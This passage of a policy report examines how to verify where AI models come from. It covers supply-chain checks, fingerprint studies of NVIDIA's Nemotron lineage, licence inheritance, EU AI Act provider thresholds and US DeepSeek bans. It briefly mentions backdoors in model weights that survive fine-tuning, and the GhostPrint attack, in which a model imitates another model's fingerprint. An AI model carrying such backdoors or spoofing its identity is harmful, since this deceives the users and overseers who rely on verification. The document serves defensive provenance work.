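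A file hash works in much the same way for a single file. It is only as reliable as its source, because a hash copied from a fake model's page will match the fake model. A company that checks only the weight file's hash learns nothing about the scripts, configuration and templates that come with it.

The four checks would have given quite different results for the problems described here:

| | Account name taken over | Hidden program (Mir2k) | Fake package with no model | Backdoor in the weights |
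|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Blocks the new model | Blocks the later template but keeps the hidden program | No help on a first download | No help if the pinned version has it |
| Trusted file hash | Detects changed files | Detects changes to a known file | Detects that the file is wrong or missing | Detects changes to a known file |
| Malware scan | Finds harmful code it recognises | Can miss the compressed program | Missed the Qwen2 fake | Not designed for this |
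| Weight comparison | Detects different weights only | Finds nothing wrong | Finds no weights to compare | May still report a close match |

Weight comparison is most useful when no trusted hash exists, as with most community fine-tunes and quantized copies. It can confirm that a package advertised as a Qwen2 fine-tune contains one. It can also help explain a hash mismatch: if a file labeled as an official release has the wrong hash but almost the same weights as the original, someone has altered it or saved it differently, and comparing the tensors one by one will show where it differs. An examiner should read the weight file directly, as modelDNA does. DARA, which checks architecture labels, has to load and run the model, so it is safest to use on an isolated computer.

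Pinning blocks corrections as well as attacks, so a company that pins a base model will keep using a faulty version after the developer fixes it. The company has to follow the developer's announcements to learn of fixes, and if the model card names the wrong base, the company will follow the wrong developer.

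## Nemotron, Qwen and the rules that depend on a model's lineage

NVIDIA, the American chip company, publishes the Nemotron family of language models. It built some of them on Alibaba's Qwen weights, some on Meta's Llama weights and some on weights it trained itself. Licences, European documentation duties and American bans on Chinese AI may apply to a model because of the weights its developer started from. Sorting models by their publisher's country would label every Nemotron model American and could miss these rules.

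NVIDIA documents where its Nemotron models came from, so the family is a good test of whether a model's lineage can still be detected after another company has retrained and renamed it. Chang and colleagues published such a test in August 2026, using Cisco's Model Provenance Kit together with a fingerprint from VAIL, a company that develops ways to check which model is running. VAIL stands for Verifiable Artificial Intelligence Layer, according to Resilient Cyber's *You Can't Trust What You Can't Verify*. Cisco and VAIL would both benefit if more organisations checked their models' lineage.

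### Two fingerprints and a count of neighbours

Cisco's half of the study used the kit's identity score, which compares weights. VAIL's fingerprint measures behaviour instead. Its program runs every model on the same fixed tokens and records the logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token. From these it calculates a matrix A that approximates how the model turns inputs into outputs:

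output ≈ A × input.

The fingerprint lists the sizes of A's eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction it doesn't turn. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, −3) has eigenvalues 2 and −3, so its fingerprint would be (2, 3). Comparing two models' lists gives a similarity between 0 and 1.

Reordering a model's hidden units to disguise a copy doesn't change the logits, so it shouldn't affect VAIL's fingerprint. But the method needs the logits, and many commercial services return only text.

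For each Nemotron model, the researchers ranked all the other models in a catalogue by similarity and looked at the nearest ones. They took the nearest 15 in Cisco's catalogue of 184 models and the nearest 100 in VAIL's catalogue of 1,159. They then calculated

enrichment = Qwen's share of the neighbours / Qwen's share of the catalogue.

A value of 1 means that Qwen models turn up among the neighbours as often as they would by chance.

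| Nemotron models built on | Cisco: models | Cisco: Qwen share of neighbours | VAIL: models | VAIL: Qwen share of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 22 | 20.9% | 27 | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 9 | 11.9% | 10 | 20.4% |
| Llama weights | 6 | 0.0% | 9 | 3.9% |
| *Qwen's share of the catalogue* | | *12.0%* | | *14.9%* |

For the models with Qwen weights, the enrichment was 1.74 with Cisco's method (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.02) and 1.89 with VAIL's (1.53 to 2.24). For all the Nemotron models together, it was 1.27 with Cisco's method (the interval just includes 1) and 1.46 with VAIL's.

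Qwen's popularity doesn't explain the result. Models from Google and Meta have no documented Qwen weights. In the same count, Google's models had Qwen neighbours about as often as chance predicts or slightly less often, and Meta's had far fewer.

The effect is still smaller than one might expect for models that contain Qwen weights. An enrichment of 1.74 means that about three of the 15 nearest models were Qwen models, compared with just under two by chance. One likely reason is that "Qwen" covers many separately trained sizes and generations. A Nemotron model's closest relatives may also be other Nemotron models with the same base, which the study counts as NVIDIA's.

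### The ordering test

The researchers had predicted that models with Qwen weights would have the most Qwen neighbours, followed by those with NVIDIA's own weights and then those with Llama weights. They checked this with the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which compares every pair of models from different groups and counts the pairs that are in the predicted order, with ties normally counting as half.

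VAIL's three groups form 27 × 10 + 27 × 9 + 10 × 9 = 603 such pairs, and the count was 480, or 80%. Chance would give about half. Cisco's groups form 384 pairs, and the count was 347, or 90%.

The researchers calculated p-values by comparing each count with the counts from 100,000 random shuffles of the models among the groups. No shuffle matched Cisco's result (p = 0.00001), and one matched VAIL's (p = 0.00002).

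These p-values are probably too small, because the test treats the models as independent. Sixteen of VAIL's 27 models with Qwen weights come from three series, OpenCodeReasoning, OpenMath and OpenReasoning, and models in the same series are likely to resemble each other. The pattern is strong enough that it would probably remain significant under a stricter test.

### Why a group pattern doesn't identify a parent

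The two groups overlap too much to tell from the Qwen share of a single model's neighbours whether it has Qwen weights or NVIDIA's own. With VAIL's method, that share ran from 0% to 54% for models with Qwen weights and from 1% to 38% for models with NVIDIA's. With Cisco's method, it ran from 7% to 33% in both groups, which is one to five neighbours out of 15.

The study also took every model's group from NVIDIA's documentation, so it confirms a known pattern and doesn't discover any new parent models. Directly comparing one Nemotron model with its declared base would give better evidence of the link between them, but the study reports only neighbourhoods.

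The models with NVIDIA's own weights had more Qwen neighbours than chance predicts under VAIL's method, but not under Cisco's. NVIDIA has documented that it uses Qwen models to generate training data, so these models may have learned some of Qwen's behaviour without inheriting its weights. That would fit what each method measures. But the difference could also come from the small size of the group, which has only nine or ten models, or from differences between the catalogues, and Chang and colleagues write that they can't separate these explanations.

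Someone can also fake a behavioural fingerprint. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), a paper on identifying the models inside programming tools, cites an attack called GhostPrint, in which a provider tunes a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists ordinary conditions that can also disturb such tests, including random sampling, hidden system prompts, refusals and later updates to the model.

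### Licences that follow the weights

Licences are the most common reason a model's parent matters legally. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2024) studies 760,460 models on Hugging Face and distinguishes permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, from copyleft licences, such as the GPL. Permissive licences typically require only attribution and licence notices. Copyleft licences require anyone who distributes a derived work to use the same licence or a compatible one.

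Licences written for AI models often limit how the models can be used. According to Stalnaker and colleagues, Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences restrict products with more than 700 million monthly users. They also restrict using Llama to train other models, unless the developer releases the new models as derivatives of Llama under the same licence. This restriction can apply to distillation, so comparing weights could miss a breach.

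Only 37.8% of the models had a machine-readable licence. The researchers also checked 274,104 declared parent-child links and found that the two models had different licences in 66,460 of them (24%).

| Parent's and child's licences | Links | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Both have one, but nothing in common | 36,441 | Depends on the two licences |
| Only the parent has one | 19,435 | Users don't see the parent's conditions |
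| Only the child has one | 10,548 | The child's publisher may have had no right to grant it |
| One of several licences added or removed | 36 | Depends on the licences |

A child model's licence can differ from its parent's without breaching it. In 1,241 cases, the parent had the Apache licence and the child had the MIT licence, as with Rio 3.5. This is lawful if the Apache terms still cover the inherited part. In 7,427 cases, a child of an Apache model had a licence that forbids commercial use, and Apache generally lets developers put stricter terms on their own changes.

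The opposite change is more worrying. In 11,001 cases the parent's licence forbade commercial use but the child had the Apache licence, which allows it. (This is 17% of all differences. Stalnaker and colleagues say 30%, but their table shows that 30% is the share of complete changes.) Suppose a university publishes a model for non-commercial use only, a hobbyist fine-tunes it and labels the result Apache 2.0, and a company puts the fine-tune in a product. The company may be in breach of the university's licence even though it checked the licence on the fine-tune. Another 1,180 children had parents whose licence forbids derivatives.

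It is less certain that these are breaches in law, because a licence permits things that copyright would otherwise forbid, and lawyers haven't settled how copyright applies to trained models. Stalnaker and colleagues write that the 1,180 cases are violations if a fine-tuned model counts as a derivative of its base.

The researchers also checked whether models followed a rule in the Llama 3 licence that the names of derived models must begin with "llama3". Of 3,335 models with this licence, only 473 (14%) complied. This figure is probably too low, because the researchers searched for "llama3" as one word and many publishers write "Llama-3". Even so, only 73% of the names contained "llama" anywhere.

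Some publishers try to comply with licence terms but can't find out how. One developer made a quantized copy of a merged model whose creator had listed its licence only as "other". Because the merge came from Llama 2, the developer added Meta's licence as well and asked Hugging Face how the two licences applied together, but Hugging Face had no official position.

These counts cover only links that publishers declared. Many publishers leave out the parent, and in those cases nobody can compare the licences until modelDNA or a similar tool has identified it. A licensing team can then check whether the child's publisher followed the parent's terms.

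### When a fine-tuner takes on a provider's duties

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too. The European Commission (2025) addressed this in guidelines. It considers a modifier a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and it offers a rough test:

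training compute for the modification / training compute for the original > 1/3.

Most fine-tunes fall far below this. For a model of a given size, compute is roughly proportional to the amount of training text. If a model was originally trained on 2 trillion tokens, fine-tuning it on 2 billion takes about 0.1% of the original compute.

Composer 2 is an exception because, by the company's own figures, Cursor's training used about three times the original model's compute, or about nine times the threshold. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model and Cursor offers it in the EU, the test suggests that Cursor is its provider.

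A modifier who doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it has to use a fixed threshold instead:

| Original model | Compute known | Compute unknown |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | One third of the original | 3.3 × 10²² operations |
| General-purpose with systemic risk | One third of the original | 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |

If a base model without systemic risk took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a modifier who knows this can use up to 3 × 10²⁴ before becoming a provider. The limit is ninety times lower for a modifier who doesn't know. A developer with a poorly documented base model may therefore have to do more paperwork than a competitor who made the same changes to a well-documented one.

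The test is hard to apply to merges. A merge takes almost no training compute, so it would fall below any of these thresholds even if the result were much more capable than one of its parents. Rio 3.5 scored far above Qwen3.5 on several benchmarks but close to Nex-N2-Pro, so whether it changed "significantly" depends on which parent counts as the original.

A modifier who does become a provider needs to cover only the modification in the documentation, copyright policy and public summary of training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. Its provider then has to notify the Commission and meet the additional safety obligations.

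The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the guidelines aren't legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

These rules give developers some reason to be honest about which base model they used. A company that lightly fine-tunes another maker's model and says so normally has none of a provider's duties. If it presents the same model as built from scratch, it is in effect claiming to be the provider of the whole model.

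### Do the US bans on DeepSeek cover derived models?

American restrictions on Chinese models mostly name the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek and its parent company, High Flyer. NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B is a useful test case for these restrictions. According to Chang and colleagues, NVIDIA documents that it made the model by further training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. DeepSeek had made that earlier model by training a Qwen model from Alibaba, another Chinese company, on answers from DeepSeek's R1 model.

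| Rule | Who has to follow it | What it covers | Does it cover AceReason-Nemotron-7B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State bans, 2025 | Users of state government devices | DeepSeek's application | Probably not |
| Defence act for 2026, section 1532 | The Pentagon and its contractors | AI from DeepSeek, High Flyer and certain other companies | Unclear |
| Defence act for 2026, section 6604 | Intelligence agencies | DeepSeek, as a "covered application" | Unclear |
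| Homeland Security order, 2026 | Most civilian federal agencies | DeepSeek's models and technology developed using them | Apparently yes |

The state bans were the earliest. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that New York banned DeepSeek's application from state-managed devices and networks, citing surveillance and censorship, and that Virginia followed a day later. Such a ban is easy to follow because an administrator can look for the application by name, but the ban doesn't obviously apply to a model that another company built on DeepSeek's published weights.

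Congress went further in the annual defence act for 2026. Section 1532 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove the covered AI, according to ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*. Contractors may not use it in Pentagon work. The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers case by case, for example for scientific research.

Summaries of Section 1532 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act differ on which AI it covers. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, describes covered AI by its developer: DeepSeek, High Flyer, companies associated with High Flyer, and others that are on specific lists or subject to foreign influence. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a ban on AI systems "domiciled" in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea or subject to foreign influence or control.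 The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* also refers to systems from those four countries.

On either description, AceReason is a hard case. NVIDIA, an American company, developed and published it, but started from weights that DeepSeek had developed. A strict reader could say that the model still contains DeepSeek's AI. The law firm Freshfields advises contractors that the definition requires checking both the origins and the ownership of an AI system. A contractor who checked only the publisher would miss the link to DeepSeek.

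The rule for intelligence agencies uses the term "covered application", according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. That term fits DeepSeek's own app and service better than a derived model on an agency's own computers.

The Department of Homeland Security's order is the only one of these rules that plainly extends to other companies' work. It dates from late July 2026, and the department made it public on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) reports that agencies must remove DeepSeek's models and any technology developed using them. AceReason seems to fit that description, but most Nemotron models with Qwen weights don't, because Qwen is Alibaba's.

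"Developed using" most clearly covers a fine-tune of DeepSeek's weights, but it may also cover a model that only learned from DeepSeek's answers. Read literally, it could even cover an ordinary program that someone wrote with DeepSeek's help, and no test of a model would detect that. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls third-party products a major tracking challenge. Agencies will mostly have to ask their suppliers, who may not know whether DeepSeek was used.

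### What a signature proves

A supplier can answer such a question with a record the model's maker has signed. To sign a model, the maker calculates a hash of the weight file and combines it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that this maker signed exactly this file.

An Internet-Draft by Sharif proposes signed records for each stage of a model's life, from the training data to individual answers. For the data, the maker hashes every document, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left. With four documents, where h is the hash function and "+" joins two hashes,

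root = h( h(h(d₁) + h(d₂)) + h(h(d₃) + h(d₄)) ).

The maker signs the root. Changing any document would change the root, so the maker can't replace the list later without detection. This still doesn't show that the maker trained on those documents and no others.

The draft also includes a record that links a quantized model to the full-precision original and states a limit on the rounding error in each layer. An outsider with both files can check this record by subtracting one set of weights from the other and seeing whether the differences stay within the limits.

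*The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes a seal for online services, where customers can't see the model. The provider would sign each response together with a model identifier and its own identity. Customers could then check which model the provider claims to have used and whether the company behind that model had authorised the service. However, the identifier for Composer 2 could simply be "Composer 2", which wouldn't reveal that Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5.

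Project VAIL's *Stochastic Computation needs Verifiable Computing* describes a plan to use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer. This would stop a provider from secretly substituting a cheaper model, but it wouldn't show where the model came from.

Both Internet-Drafts are proposals from individuals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. Nobody has to follow them, and Flores's draft expires in February 2027 unless someone renews or adopts it. Working tools for signing models exist, including one that the Open Source Security Foundation released in 2025.

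A signature proves who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but the statement itself may be wrong. IplanRio could have signed Rio 3.5's weights together with the original model card, and the signature would have been valid even though the card left out Nex-N2-Pro. Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable training of AI models* explains that a developer has no technical way to prove to someone else how it trained a model, and that competition gives developers reasons to under-report what they did. Checkpoints from the training run, like those Upstage displayed, give an examiner who receives the files some evidence of how the model was trained.

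### Bills of materials and later tests

An AI bill of materials is a structured list of what went into a model. Here the maker supplies the list to customers, whereas Ren and colleagues compiled theirs from other people's code for research. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, can also describe AI models. Chang and colleagues suggest the list could name the base model, the derivation method, the main datasets, any teacher models, the licences, and everyone who can access or update the model after release.

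Later tests can check some of these entries much better than others.

| Entry | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| Base model | Compare the weights, if both files are available |
| Parents of a merge | Calculate the mixing shares, if the candidates include the real parents |
| Teacher model | Compare behaviour, which gives only a hint, or examine the training data |
| Training data | Look for traces in the model's answers, which can't show that the list is complete |
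| Who can update the model or receive its data | Inspect the contracts and the network, since the weights contain no answer |

The maker's record is therefore most valuable for facts that tests can't recover, such as the teacher model and the training data. False statements about these facts are also the least likely to be discovered. A buyer can ask for the record, test what it says about the base model, and ask the maker to explain any mismatch.

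A software prototype called Stemma infers a model's lineage from a small sample of its weights, works out which licences should follow from that lineage, and writes the result as a bill of materials. Its documentation warns that the inferences can be wrong and are never a finding of infringement. Such a file can look just like a bill of materials written by the model's maker, so it should label each entry as declared or inferred.

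The AI Act comes closest to requiring such records, although it doesn't prescribe any of these formats. According to the European Commission, providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give developers who build on their models a separate description, including where the training data came from. Providers of free and open-source models may be exempt from both requirements unless the model has systemic risk, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption leaves a large gap because developers most often build on open models.

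### Is a publisher's nationality a useful test?

A rule based on nationality is easy to apply because an agency can usually find out who publishes a model and where that company is based in a few minutes, without downloading any weights. The company's nationality determines which courts have jurisdiction, whether sanctions apply and which government could force the company to hand over data. A government may also prefer domestic suppliers for economic reasons, in which case nationality is exactly what it needs to know.

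Some of the US government's stated concerns about DeepSeek are of this kind. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that they include servers in China and the possibility that China could obtain sensitive data. These are good reasons to keep officials off DeepSeek's own app, but they don't apply to a copy of the weights on an agency's own server if that server sends nothing to DeepSeek and accepts no updates from it.

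China rejects the security argument. According to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, its foreign ministry accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security", and its commerce ministry called the measures discriminatory. Neither statement distinguishes between an app that sends data to China and a model that runs elsewhere.

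A better argument for restricting the weights themselves is that a developer could plant a backdoor that survives further training, as Zhan and colleagues did. This is a reason to care who trained the original weights, wherever the model runs. But an American fine-tune of those weights could carry the same backdoor, so a rule that bans a Chinese model and permits every American model built on it would leave most of the risk in place.

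A ban on models from Chinese publishers would exclude none of the 46 Nemotron models in VAIL's catalogue, whereas a ban on models with Chinese weights would exclude at least 27 (59%). The percentage is the same in Cisco's smaller catalogue. Neither catalogue is a random sample, so the share among all of NVIDIA's models may differ.

Chang and colleagues recommend neither rule. They argue that a regulator should first decide which risk it wants to control and then ask for evidence about that risk. For data leaks and remote interference, the evidence is who hosts the model, who receives its data and who can update it. For inherited faults, it is the model's lineage and the results of security tests. Cisco adds that a country label can make two very different situations look the same, such as a Chinese company's online service and an unchanged copy of a Chinese model on a customer's isolated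 computer.

This is more sensible than a single label, but it is harder for agencies to apply. They can check a publisher's address in minutes, but a test for a backdoor may miss one that is there. A government that distrusts a developer could reasonably ban all its weights because it can't test them well enough. To be consistent, it would have to trace those weights into other companies' products, which the available records and tests only partly allow. They work best for a model like AceReason, whose publisher named its source and released the weights.
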